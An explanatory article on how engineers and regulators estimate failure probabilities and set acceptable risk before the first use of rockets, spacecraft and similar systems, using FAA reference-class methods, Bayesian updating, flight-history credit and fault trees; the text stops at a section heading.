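# Setting failure probabilities and acceptable risk before the first use of high-consequence systems

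## What a first-use risk decision involves

On 12 March 2026 NASA finished its readiness review for Artemis II, the first crewed flight of the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule. Managers told reporters that four astronauts could leave for a trip around the Moon on 1 April. Reporters asked repeatedly how dangerous the flight would be, but the managers declined to give a number, as Wall (2026) recounts in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Now Targeting April 1 for Artemis II’s Launch Around The Moon* (2026), engineers had assessed the components and subsystems individually, but the rocket as a whole had flown only once, which was too little data for a realistic figure. The launch went ahead on 1 April. Anyone who approves such a flight accepts some chance of disaster, even if no one states how large it is.

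First use is the first time a system operates where its failure can do serious harm, as opposed to a test where it cannot. Before then, someone has to judge how likely the system is to fail and whether that is acceptable, with little or no operating record to go on. This problem comes up with new reactors, aircraft, dams, drugs, driverless cars and AI models. First use can come at different times for different people. The Space Launch System could have dropped debris on people when it flew without a crew in 2022, but it did not put astronauts at risk until 2026, when it first carried a crew.

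### Probability, consequence and risk

The probability of failure is the chance that the system fails during a stated use, and the consequence is the harm that follows. Risk combines the two. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), a NASA document for craft that carry people beyond low Earth orbit, defines risk this way and includes in it the uncertainty about both the probability and the consequence. A risk assessment therefore has to establish what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what would follow.

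The simplest way to combine probability and consequence is to multiply them. A 1 in 100 chance of killing four people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing 40,000 both come to 0.04 expected deaths. Few people would treat those two risks alike, which is a good reason to consider probability and consequence separately as well. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, lists the factors that link a rocket failure to public harm in its *Flight Safety Analysis (FSA) Workshop #2* (2024): how the vehicle fails, where the debris falls, how many people are there, and how well their buildings or ships protect them. A rocket with a poor record can therefore pose little risk to the public if it flies over empty ocean.

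### Starting from a prior

Before a system's first flight, analysts have no operating record from which to estimate its probability of failure, so they start by assigning a prior probability. Once the system has flown, they use Bayes' rule to calculate how much its record should change that estimate.

An imaginary new rocket either has a sound design and fails on 2% of flights, or has a serious flaw and fails on 40%. Experience with similar rockets suggests that the two cases are equally likely. Out of 100 such rockets, 50 would be sound and 50 flawed. On their first flights, one sound rocket and 20 flawed ones would fail on average, so the prior probability of failure is 21%.

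Now the rocket flies once and succeeds. Of the 100 imagined rockets, 49 sound ones and 30 flawed ones would have done the same, so the chance that this one has the flaw is 30 in 79. In symbols:

P(flaw | success) = P(success | flaw) × P(flaw) / P(success) = 0.60 × 0.50 / 0.79 ≈ 0.38

After one success, the probability that the next flight fails is 0.38 × 40% plus 0.62 × 2%, or about 16%, only slightly below the 21% estimated before the first flight. A failure would have raised it to 38%, assuming nobody found and fixed the flaw, because 20 of the 21 rockets that fail on their first flight are flawed.

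A more hopeful analyst might think that only one such rocket in ten has the flaw. That analyst's estimate of the failure probability starts at about 6% and falls to about 4% after the same successful flight. Both analysts have done the arithmetic correctly, but their estimates still differ nearly fourfold. Ten successes in a row would bring the estimates almost together, at 2.3% and 2.0%, but a first-use decision comes before those flights, when the estimate depends mostly on the prior. A cautious analyst will often choose a skeptical prior, which assumes that a new system is about as unreliable as comparable systems were when new, until evidence shows otherwise. *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) applied Bayes' rule to SpaceX's Falcon 9.

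### What the number has to specify

A failure probability of 1 in 50 can be interpreted only if its author states what counts as failure, who it harms, and what exposure the probability covers.

The definition of failure alone can raise the estimated failure rate by about two-thirds. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) reports that 52 of 795 American orbital launches between 1980 and 2015 had what it calls a launch vehicle error, a rate of 6.5%. In 31 of them, the payload never reached orbit. Another 13 left it in an unintended orbit, and the remaining eight reached the right orbit, but not as planned or with damage from the ascent. Counting only the payloads that never reached orbit gives a failure rate of 3.9%. That definition also counts the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, in 2003, as a success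 because it reached orbit, even though foam from its fuel tank had holed the wing during ascent and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven aboard.

Safety regulators define failure differently again. For public safety purposes, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) counted a launch as a failure when the vehicle did not complete every phase of normal flight, whatever happened to the satellite. Some cases are not clearly successes or failures. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft guide for launch companies, gives the example of a booster that lands and is then destroyed by a fuel leak that could have destroyed it during either of two earlier engine burns. The analyst may count each burn as half a failure and half a success.

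NASA distinguishes loss of mission from loss of crew. Bayt defines loss of mission as the loss of the flight's primary objectives or the inability to complete them, and loss of crew as death or permanently debilitating injury to one or more crew members. Harm to the public is a third outcome, with its own analysis. The probabilities of these outcomes can differ widely. Suppose a rocket taking four astronauts to a space station for a month's work could make the same trip 10,000 times in the same condition. On 500 trips, the rocket fails to get them there or they cannot do the work. An escape system or an early return saves the crew on 460 of those trips, and the crew dies on the other 40. On another ten trips, the crew completes the work but dies when the heat shield fails on the way back. Debris from one of the failed launches injures somebody on the ground.

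| Outcome | Trips out of 10,000 | Probability per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of mission | 500 | 1 in 20 |
| Loss of crew | 50 | 1 in 200 |
| Harm to the public | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

These three figures can differ for the same rocket and all be correct. Loss of crew can occur without loss of mission, since ten crews died after completing their missions. An escape system can lower the second figure without changing the first.

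Who is exposed also affects how an analyst should handle uncertainty. In an example from the FAA guide, a rocket's failures seem to divide evenly between its first and second stages, give or take ten percentage points. At Vandenberg in California, the public is more exposed while the first stage burns, so a cautious analyst assigns 60% of the failures to that stage. At Cape Canaveral in Florida, the second stage matters more, so the analyst assigns 60% to the second stage of the same rocket. Risk limits also depend on who is exposed. The FAA's workshop slides define hazard areas on land where the chance of a casualty reaches 1 in 100,000 for staff of neighbouring launch operations, but 1 in 1,000,000 for everyone else.

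Exposure is the easiest of these to overlook. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* gives two loss-of-crew limits for the first Artemis Moon landings, 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 from launch to splashdown. Both limits cover the same astronauts and the same kind of harm, but over different parts of the journey.

Aviation risk figures are easier to misread because aviation counts both hours and flights. The International Federation of Airworthiness puts the accident rate of the 1970s at roughly four per million hours of operation. Multiplying that rate by the length of a trip gives the risk of the trip only if the danger builds up steadily in the air. MathPages, an unsigned reference site, illustrates this with two aircraft systems, each with a one in a billion chance per hour of failing catastrophically on an aircraft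 that makes ten-hour flights. If both are moved to an aircraft that makes two-hour flights, the hourly rate stays the same for a system whose danger grows with time in the air, but rises fivefold for one that is dangerous once per flight, even though the system itself hasn't changed. A reactor runs all year, so a yearly figure suits it better. An AI release has no natural length, so anyone giving a probability "per release" has to specify how long the model stays in use and how many people can use it.

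### Why the first use is different

The Code of Federal Regulations lists the past experience that can inform an estimate of a launch's failure probability. It includes experience with similar designs, with how a company assembles a vehicle and tests it as a whole, and with the people who develop and operate it, though each of these is limited at first use.

Before a system's first use, its design errors are still hidden. According to the FAA guide, first flights have failed more often than later ones because defects in design, process and manufacturing are more likely to appear then. In the survey by Go and colleagues, design accounted for 35% of the 52 launch vehicle errors and process accounted for 48%. The process group includes mistakes in manufacture, assembly, inspection, repair and software. The split is rough because the researchers assigned each failure only one cause, even where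 two would have been reasonable, but most of these faults existed before the countdown began. *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging*, by Morse, Putney and Fragola, likewise finds that observed spacecraft failures tend to come from systemic defects or human error and seldom from a component failing.

The usual protection against a broken component is a spare, but a spare of the same design has the same design errors. This problem is worst in software. Bayt warns that if four computers run identical code and meet a condition the programmers did not foresee, all four can fail together.

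Parts that work well separately may also harm each other. In 1986 hot gas leaking past a seal in one of Challenger's boosters struck the fuel tank beside it. On Columbia, the tank shed foam onto the wing. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, point out that such interactions may have little to do with how engineers meant the parts to work together. Tests of single subsystems tend to miss them, and tests of the whole vehicle in flight conditions cost too much to repeat often. Under the FAA guide, a company therefore gets less credit for its record, or none, when it assembles a rocket from stages that have all flown before but never together. Artemis II had a milder version of this problem. Its capsule and rocket had flown together once, but the capsule did not then have its full life-support system, according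 to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (2026). First use does not reveal every such fault. Challenger broke up on the shuttle programme's 25th flight and Columbia on its 113th.

Inexperienced people make more mistakes, and the FAA's categories suggest they have a lot to learn. The FAA guide mentions a criterion that counts a developer as experienced once it has produced at least one vehicle with a demonstrated failure probability of 33% or less, which is a low bar by the standards of almost any other industry.

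Use gradually removes these handicaps as failures and near misses reveal faults and engineers correct them, a process known as reliability growth. The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, found from the record of more than 800 launches that rocket families with more experience behind them are more reliable. That experience does not automatically carry over to the next design. Go and colleagues found that design and process errors occurred at a fairly steady rate across 36 years of American launches, probably because builders kept changing their vehicles. An analyst who applies a mature system's failure rate to a new one will therefore be too optimistic. *Launch vehicle reliability growth* (Mattenberger, Leszczynski and colleagues, 2012) calls comparing new rockets on their mature risk alone potentially "dangerously misleading".

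### Two separate questions

A first-use risk decision requires an estimate of how likely failure is and a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. The likelihood of failure is a question of fact, even if the evidence supports only a wide range. The acceptable risk depends on what the flight or product is worth, who bears the danger and whether they agreed to it, so no amount of test data can determine it.

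People easily confuse a risk estimate with a risk threshold, the level above which a use needs special approval or may not go ahead. Wall reported the 1 in 30 figure for an Artemis landing as an estimate, whereas SpacePolicyOnline and Spaceflight Now described it as a threshold. If it is a threshold, the actual risk could be well above or below 1 in 30.

Dezfuli and colleagues give the two jobs to different parts of an organisation. The unit that builds or supplies the system has to show that it meets the safety requirement, and the unit above it has to justify the requirement. This seems wise, since anyone who must both estimate a risk and get it under a limit has a reason to understate it. Even an honest estimate below the limit is not enough. Bayt says that calculated probabilities rest on assumptions and cannot by themselves establish that a system is safe.

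The work proceeds roughly in this order:

1. Find comparable systems and compute a starting probability from their early record.
2. Correct the engineering analysis for the kinds of failure it leaves out.
3. Work out how much the tests so far can prove.
4. Set the acceptable level of risk, with special care over catastrophes that could happen only once.
5. Allow for the crew, the size of the consequences and any other constraints.
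6. Decide whether to go, wait or test again.
7. Update the estimate after first use.

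## Finding comparable systems and computing a starting probability

Analysts usually take a new rocket's prior probability of failure from the early flights of other rockets. The reference class is the set of past systems that an analyst judges similar enough to inform the estimate. Choosing that class matters more than the arithmetic that follows. For a new rocket, plausible classes give failure rates from 10% to more than 70%.

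### The FAA's method for a rocket without a record

In 2000 the FAA proposed assigning every new expendable rocket a failure probability of 0.31 for each of its first 15 flights and 0.10 for each of the next 15. By 2005, when it published its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles*, the agency considered that method too rigid and had turned to the historical record. Working with the US Air Force, it examined launches worldwide from 1980 to 2002 and found that the outcome of a new rocket's first two launches depended heavily on its developer's experience. Developers with no previous successful launch failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18.

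Those records give failure rates of 73% and 28%, but the FAA's starting figures are higher. For a vehicle that has completed fewer than two flights, the agency takes the upper end of a 60% two-sided confidence interval. The calculation assumes that every launch in the class has the same unknown failure probability, p, and that one launch does not affect another. The upper confidence limit is then the value of p at which a record this good, with eight failures or fewer in 11 launches, would occur only 20% of the time:

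Σ (k = 0 to 8) C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k) = 0.20, so p ≈ 0.86

C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 11 launches fail. The lower limit, at which eight or more failures would occur 20% of the time, is 0.55. For five failures in 18 launches, the interval runs from 0.18 to 0.40. The starting failure probability is the upper limit, so a first-time developer starts at 0.86 and an experienced one at 0.40. Both figures apply to the first two flights, unless the FAA finds a reason to adjust them.

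The main reason to use the upper limit is that the records are short. Eleven launches of newcomers' rockets could easily include fewer failures than the rockets' true failure probability would produce on average. The FAA uses the result to estimate the danger to people on the ground, so too low a figure could expose them to more risk than the rules allow, while too high a figure may require the company to use a less convenient route. The gap between the upper limit and the observed failure rate shrinks as launches accumulate. With 50 failures in 180 launches, the same rate as 5 in 18, the limit would be 0.31 instead of 0.40.

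The amount of caution is still a choice. A 90% interval would have put the two starting figures at 0.92 and 0.50. Independent reviewers told the FAA that parts of its method were less rigorous than classical statistics, but they accepted that the data were too scarce for anything stricter and considered the method's caution a strength. That caution suits public safety better than other decisions. An insurer pricing cover for a satellite on an experienced developer's new rocket needs a best estimate, and 28% is a better starting point for that than 40%.

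The result also depends on which events analysts count. Under the FAA's 2005 definition, a flight begins when the vehicle first moves relative to its launch platform. On 28 May 2026, Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded during an engine test on its pad in Florida and severely damaged the launch site. Because the rocket had not lifted off, that definition would exclude the explosion from New Glenn's flight history. Analysts would have to account for such accidents separately.

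### Judging similarity

The FAA's 2005 guide listed other ways to narrow the class, such as by design or by country, but there were too few launches to divide the record that finely. The agency's newer draft circular, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, goes further in using similarity.

The FAA's notice *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025), dated 25 August, invited comments on the draft until 24 September. The draft was still not final in April 2026, when the FAA's list of issued guidance, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, did not include it. A later draft, the FAA's *Guidance on Submitting an Application for a Part 450 Vehicle Operator License*, also leaves it out of the related documents. More changes may follow, since the agency plans a broader overhaul of launch licensing in 2027, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. The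 FAA (2026) announced in March that all launch licensing now falls under a single rule, Part 450. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, that rule already requires a failure probability estimate that accounts for all previous flights of vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances.

The FAA suggests judging similarity by the vehicle, its builder's approach to reliability, and the organisation behind it. Comparisons between vehicles cover features such as propellants, boosters, control systems and heat shields, as well as how much of the technology has already worked in flight. The right systems for comparison can change during a single mission. When a winged spacecraft returns to Earth, for example, capsules may be good comparators during the period of heaviest loads but poor ones during the glide.

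The approach to reliability matters because companies that launch early and learn from failures generally lose more of their first vehicles than builders that try to remove weaknesses before launch, as US government programmes traditionally have. An analyst can rarely see another company's hazard analyses, so the FAA accepts indirect evidence, including the standards a rocket had to meet and the value of its payloads. A rocket that carried people or an expensive satellite has probably had more scrutiny than one that carried a demonstration payload. When assessing an organisation, the FAA considers its safety culture and the independence, training and turnover of its safety staff.

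An analyst can count a past flight in full, leave it out, or give it a weight between 0 and 1, with less weight when little is known about how similar it was. The same approach applies when a builder changes its own rocket. The FAA treats the changes from Falcon 1 to the first version of Falcon 9, and from that version to Falcon 9 v1.1, as significant upgrades that make earlier flights less relevant or irrelevant. A redesigned joint or a refined guidance program does not have that effect. If it did, a company could exclude its past failures by treating the rocket as new after every repair.

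### Testing whether two groups really differ

With enough criteria, an analyst can divide any record into groups with different failure rates, and some of those differences will be luck. The FAA's suggested check is to compare the range of failure probabilities that each group's record supports. For a group with r failures and s successes, a beta distribution can describe that range. This is a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, with two parameters:

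α = r + 0.5 and β = s + 0.5

The added halves come from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption that carries the weight of one imaginary flight, counted as half a success and half a failure. The mean of the curve is α / (α + β).

The FAA's example covers the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators, 67 flights with 19 failures. It divides them into high, medium and low groups according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the vehicle used a brand-new engine. The high group had 10 failures in 14 flights, so α is 10.5, β is 4.5 and the mean failure probability is 0.70. The medium group had 4 failures in 27 flights, for a mean of 0.16, and the low group had 5 in 26, for a mean of 0.20.

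The curve for the high group barely overlaps the others, so the FAA treats that group as distinct. The medium and low curves overlap so much that the FAA sees no reason to separate them. The low group even has a slightly higher failure rate than the medium group, the kind of result to expect if the division between them reflects only noise. Pooling the two groups gives 9 failures in 53 flights, or 17%.

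This test offers limited protection against an analyst who tries many divisions and reports the most striking one. The FAA requires a logical reason for each criterion, which would rule out, for example, putting every fourth flight in a separate group. It also calls for a numerical threshold for significance, but in its own example it gives none and judges the difference by how the curves look.

### How the choice of class moves the answer

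Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, also counted the first two flights of new vehicles by experienced developers. They found 15 failures in 151 launches, or about 10%, compared with the FAA's 28%. The disagreement is surprising because they trace their method partly to the Common Standards Working Group, the group of federal agencies through which the FAA developed its 2005 guide.

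Much of the difference probably comes from how "new" is defined. Cross and Vesely, who both worked for NASA, counted a rocket as new if it had any significant modification, such as a new engine, a different upper stage or a different arrangement of strap-on boosters. Their list includes nine versions of the Atlas V. They also called a developer experienced only after it had at least five successful launches.

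The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006) counted 29 first flights of new rockets between January 1980 and March 2002, excluding rockets derived directly from existing ones. Of these, 14 were mission failures. The failure rates were 73% for novices and 33% for experienced companies, which correspond to 8 failures in 11 flights and 6 in 18. These appear to be the same 29 launches that the FAA used, but with one more failure among the experienced developers. Different definitions of failure could explain this, since The Space Review counted a working satellite in a poor orbit as a mission failure.

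The Aerospace Corporation (2019) found that medium-sized rockets had been more reliable than small or heavy ones, and that four of 11 small rockets had failed on their first flight. The table below gives the failure rate for each class and the starting probability that the FAA's 2005 calculation would produce.

| Reference class | Failures / flights | Failure rate | Upper limit of 60% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
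| New or modified rockets, experienced developers, 1980–2017 | 15 / 151 | 10% | 0.13 |
| New operators, medium and low groups combined | 9 / 53 | 17% | 0.23 |
| New rockets, experienced developers, 1980–2002 | 5 / 18 | 28% | 0.40 |
| New operators, all groups | 19 / 67 | 28% | 0.34 |
| Small rockets, first flight | 4 / 11 | 36% | 0.54 |
| All new rockets, first flight, 1980–2002 | 14 / 29 | 48% | 0.58 |
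| New operators, high group | 10 / 14 | 71% | 0.83 |
| Developers with no successful launch, 1980–2002 | 8 / 11 | 73% | 0.86 |

Cross and Vesely's 10% rate fits a company with 40 successful launches that adds two boosters to its existing design, and a rate near 71% fits a company building its first rocket around its first engine. The harder cases fall between these, such as a new company that hires veteran engineers and buys a proven engine. For that company, an analyst might give the 53 flights in the medium and low groups full weight and the 14 in the high group half weight, which gives (9 + 5) / (53 + 7), or 23%. Full weight for the high group and a quarter for the others would give 45%. Because the choice of weights can nearly double the estimate, it needs as much justification as the choice of class.

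Two classes of systems can have similar failure rates without being interchangeable. In *Space vehicle reliability assessment for selected medium space powers*, Norris, Bettinger and Grile (2025) found 51 failures in 538 launches by France, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Their rate of 9.5% is almost the same as Cross and Vesely's, but it would be a poor guide to a first flight in any of those countries because it covers every flight, including those of rockets that had been in service for years.

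### Defending a choice

A reference class is easiest to defend if the analyst chose it before looking at the failures. An analyst who already knows the outcomes can nearly always find a plausible reason to leave out an inconvenient failure. The analyst therefore first writes down the criteria and explains why each should affect reliability, then counts every launch that meets them.

The count also has to include companies that gave up. In The Space Review's data, novices failed on 73% of first flights, 57% of second flights and 33% of third flights. Some of that improvement came from learning, but much of it came from companies that failed twice and never tried again. A class limited to companies still in business would leave out many failed first flights, which are among the most relevant to a newcomer.

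It also helps to publish the failure rates for the nearest alternative classes. Nobody has to settle which class is better if a launch would go ahead at either 17% or 28%, but if it would go ahead only at 17%, decision-makers should know that the decision depends on a judgment about similarity.

### First flights since 2022

Most of these records are old, and rockets in general have become more reliable. The Space Review put the rate of mission failures at about 6% for all launches since 1980. From the start of 2022 to late November 2026, just under 4% of orbital launches failed or partly failed (about 50 of nearly 1,300). In 2024, eight of 259 launches failed, according to Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses*.

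It is much less clear that first flights have improved. Three of four prominent new rockets from established developers succeeded on their first flights. NASA's Space Launch System did so in 2022, and *2024 in spaceflight* lists successes for the American Vulcan and China's Long March 12, and a partial failure for Europe's Ariane 6.

Companies attempting to reach orbit for the first time have done worse. China's Gravity-1 succeeded in 2024. Payload's *Q1 2025 global orbital launch attempts by country* (2025) reported that New Glenn reached orbit in January 2025, although its planned booster landing failed. ABL's and Relativity Space's rockets failed or partly failed in 2023, as did Japan's KAIROS in 2024 and Germany's Spectrum in 2025. That makes four failures in six launches for the newcomers, compared with one in four for the established developers. These are a few well-known rockets rather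 than a full count, but the rates are close to those the FAA found two decades earlier.

Such a record quickly becomes skewed, as the four newcomers show. Only two of their rockets added a second flight to it. ABL turned to missiles and Relativity Space cancelled its rocket (Kulu, 2025, *Small Launchers 2025*). KAIROS failed again in December 2024, and Spectrum succeeded on its second attempt in September 2026.

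Definitions of a new rocket still differ. Fourteen rockets or versions of rockets made their first flights in 2026. At least six were new versions of existing designs, including an Ariane 6 with four boosters and a Vulcan with six. Cross and Vesely's definition would count those two as new, but The Space Review's would not, so the two definitions would produce different first-flight rates for 2026.

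A dam's first use is the first filling of its reservoir, when the structure and the ground beneath it first bear the full load of water. Idaho's Teton Dam collapsed during its first filling, in June 1976. The base rate for such failures is the number of dams that failed on first filling divided by the number that went through one. An annual failure rate for all dams would understate this risk because it averages the first months with decades of safe service.

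### Building an estimate from parts

A single rate for a whole class doesn't reflect the differences between its rockets. Cross and Vesely therefore sorted their 15 failures by the part that failed, and used the results to estimate the risk of a hypothetical two-stage rocket. The first stage has three liquid-fuelled engines and two solid-fuel motors, and the second has two liquid-fuelled engines. A fairing, the shell that protects the payload, has to separate during the ascent. Each of the seven engines and motors has its own thrust vector control, which steers the rocket by changing the direction of the exhaust.

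| Part | Failures / parts flown | Probability per part | Number on the rocket | Probability that any fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics (electronics and software) | 2 / 151 | 0.0132 | 1 | 0.0132 |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 / 203 | 0.0099 | 3 | 0.0293 |
| Solid motors | 1 / 161 | 0.0062 | 2 | 0.0124 |
| Upper-stage liquid engines | 3 / 148 | 0.0203 | 2 | 0.0402 |
| Stage separation | 3 / 220 | 0.0136 | 1 | 0.0136 |
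| Fairing separation | 3 / 149 | 0.0201 | 1 | 0.0201 |
| Thrust vector control | 1 / 512 | 0.0020 | 7 | 0.0136 |

If one part fails with probability q, the chance that at least one of n such parts fails is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For the three first-stage engines, that is 1 − 0.9901³, or about 0.029. The rocket succeeds only if nothing on the list fails, so its overall failure probability is:

1 − (0.9868 × 0.9707 × 0.9876 × 0.9598 × 0.9864 × 0.9799 × 0.9864) ≈ 0.134

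Adding the last column would give 0.142, which is too high because it counts a flight twice when two parts fail on it. The result of 0.134, or about 1 in 7.5, is higher than the 10% for the whole class because this rocket has more parts than the average one.

The data are too sparse to justify a third decimal place, since each row depends on no more than three failures. If one more upper-stage engine had failed in the historical record, the estimate would have been 0.146.

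### Credit for flight history

The figure of 0.134 is for a rocket whose parts are all new, but many new rockets use engines or motors that have flown before. Cross and Vesely account for this by giving those parts flights of credit. They assign a part with five flights of credit the failure probability expected after five flights. They first show how the estimate for the whole rocket would fall as it flew, if every flight succeeded.

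| Flights completed | Chance that the next flight fails | About 1 in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 7 |
| 1 | 7.0% | 14 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 21 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 28 |
| 4 | 2.9% | 35 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 41 |
| 6 | 2.1% | 48 |
| 7 | 1.8% | 55 |
| 8 | 1.6% | 62 |
| 9 | 1.5% | 68 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 75 |

A rocket of this kind with one successful flight, as the Space Launch System had before Artemis II, would have about a 1 in 14 chance of losing its next mission. This is only a rough comparison, because the Space Launch System has a different set of engines and the risk to a crew with an escape system would be lower.

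These figures fall quickly, with the first success cutting the failure probability nearly in half. Each success adds about seven to the last column, as Bayes' rule predicts when the starting estimate has only about as much weight as a single flight. In The Space Review's data, the failure rate of new rockets fell far more slowly, staying above 12% for at least their first eight launches. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because The Space Review included novices and rockets that had already failed, but the gap is still a reason to lower the estimate cautiously after each success.

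Cross and Vesely give no credit for unproven technology or for an average assurance programme (the builder's testing, inspection and review before launch). A programme that had found and corrected every hidden fault could receive the full credit of ten flights, which would lower the estimated failure probability from 1 in 7 to 1 in 75 before the first launch. For anything in between, they expect a written justification that covers the part's history, its past failures, the builder's response to them, and any additional testing.

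In the example, the solid motors use a design from earlier rockets that failed once, and the builder has since corrected the problem. The upper-stage engine has also flown on other rockets, with one design-related failure followed by many successes. Both receive five flights of credit, as do their thrust vector control systems. The first-stage engines and their steering, the avionics, the fairing and the stage separation system are new and receive no credit.

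The credit reduces the solid motors' contribution from 0.0124 to 0.0035, the upper-stage engines' from 0.0402 to 0.0049, and thrust vector control's from 0.0136 to 0.0087. The other rows stay the same. Combining all the rows as before gives a failure probability of 0.090, a third lower than the original estimate. The example contains a small error, because its figure for thrust vector control matches credit for three of the seven units, while its description covers four. Crediting all four would give an overall failure probability of 0.088.

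Most of the improvement comes from the credit given to the two upper-stage engines. Without that credit, the estimate would be 0.122, so whether a builder meets a requirement to get below 0.10 could depend on that one judgment.

### How credit goes wrong

A part's good record applies only to the conditions in which the part was used. The FAA gives the example of the seals in the space shuttle's boosters. Before Challenger's last flight, hot gas had leaked past them more often in colder weather, so a count of successful flights would have overstated their reliability on a cold morning. An engine's record may likewise not apply when the engine is moved to a heavier rocket or has to restart after a longer coast through space.

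Builders can also overstate the benefit of a fix. Cross and Vesely gave the solid motors credit partly because the builder had fixed the cause of their one failure. In its draft circular, the FAA treats such fixes as a normal part of a rocket's development and in most cases expects flights before the fix to count in full. It allows them to count for less only where there is enough evidence that the fix worked.

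Credit for individual parts also does little to account for mistakes made in putting them together. A new team can still install a proven engine badly. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems Predicated on Human Causal Factors*, like Morse and colleagues, traced past launch failures mainly to human error. Cross and Vesely themselves caution that new technology may fail in ways that have never occurred before, and historical tables cannot include those failures.

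A builder claiming credit should therefore show the estimate with and without it, part by part, so that readers can see when one generous assumption accounts for most of the difference.

### Combining early and mature estimates

Engineers usually have another estimate available, from a probabilistic risk assessment. They build it by listing the ways a system can fail and combining their probabilities. Cross and Vesely argue that such an assessment typically describes a mature rocket, whose early faults have already come to light, while their own figures describe a new one. They combine the two with a weighted average:

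p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ

Here p₀ is the estimate from the probabilistic risk assessment and pₑ is the early-flight estimate from the historical record. The weight f is 1 for a part with no flight credit and 0 for a fully mature one. It is roughly like the probability that the design still has the faults typical of a new one. For the upper-stage engines, five flights of credit reduce the failure probability per engine from 0.0203 to 0.0025, so f is 0.12.

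Suppose engineers estimate the mature risk of the whole hypothetical rocket at 1 in 500, or 0.002, and its builder claims enough credit to bring f down to 0.1. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.134, or about 0.015. That is more than seven times the engineers' figure, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the early-flight term. Halving the engineers' estimate to 1 in 1,000 would lower the result only to 0.014, while doubling f to 0.2 would raise it to 0.028.

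## Why engineering analyses understate first-use risk

Engineers get figures like the mature risk of 1 in 500 in the last example from probabilistic risk assessments. These assessments can take a great deal of work. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts, instructors, analysts and managers contributed to the one for the space shuttle, according to Hamlin, Canga and colleagues in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. For new systems, however, the total risk estimates have usually been too low, because the failures that matter most early on are the hardest for analysts to list.

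### How a fault tree produces a number

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an outcome analysts want to avoid back to its possible causes. For example, a capsule in orbit cannot fire its engine to come home if the engine has no electrical power or its fuel valve sticks shut. The tree joins these causes at an OR gate, where any one event is enough. The capsule carries two power units and needs only one, so the tree joins their failures at an AND gate, where every event has to happen.

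The analysts then give each basic event a probability, taken from tests, past use or expert judgment. If each power unit fails on 1 mission in 100 and the valve sticks on 1 in 2,500, the calculation is:

P(no power) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

P(engine cannot fire) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.0004) ≈ 0.0005

The capsule is therefore stranded on about 1 mission in 2,000. An event tree works in the other direction, starting with an event such as a debris strike and following what could happen next, including whether the crew finds the damage and can repair it. Combining the probabilities of all the scenarios that end in disaster gives the total risk.

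Because the inputs are uncertain, analysts usually report a range along with a single estimate. Hamlin and colleagues put the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 85 per mission, with a 90% range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. Such a range accounts for uncertainty about the scenarios in the model but not for scenarios that nobody thought of.

### What the total leaves out

Multiplying the two power units' failure probabilities assumes that the units fail independently. If both came from the same factory, one manufacturing defect could disable them together. Suppose 5% of power unit failures have a cause that affects both units. Suppose also that when only one unit fails, the crew has a 5% chance of switching off the good one by mistake. Suppose the design also has a 5% chance of containing an undiscovered flaw that would stop the engine on one mission in ten.

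| Causes included | Probability per mission | About 1 in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent power failures and a stuck valve | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| Adding shared causes of power failure | 0.0010 | 1,000 |
| Adding the crew's mistake | 0.0019 | 520 |
| Adding the possible design flaw | 0.0069 | 145 |

The final figure is nearly 14 times the first, and more than 70% of it comes from the possible design flaw. The probability of that flaw is also the hardest to estimate, since nobody knows what the flaw would be. An analyst who leaves it out for lack of data in effect sets its probability to zero.

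Good assessments include shared causes and human mistakes that analysts can foresee. Hamlin and colleagues put a shared failure of the shuttle's electrical power system at 1 in 5,510 per mission and a fatal crew error during entry at 1 in 1,220. Errors made long before launch are harder to include. In 1999 an American Titan IV rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit. Better hardware would not have helped, because somebody had entered a zero instead of a one in an exponent in the flight software. *Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding, 2019) describes how three safeguards failed to stop the error. The staff who checked the software did not understand it well enough, the testers used default values instead of the ones for the flight, and people at the launch site noticed something odd but did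 not pursue it.

Checks by people can also share a cause of failure. If three independent checks each miss one error in ten, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. But *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) cites a standard method in which a constant shortage of time makes human error five times as likely. If a rushed schedule had that effect on all three checks, each would miss half the errors, and one error in eight would get through.

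### What people thought the shuttle's risk was

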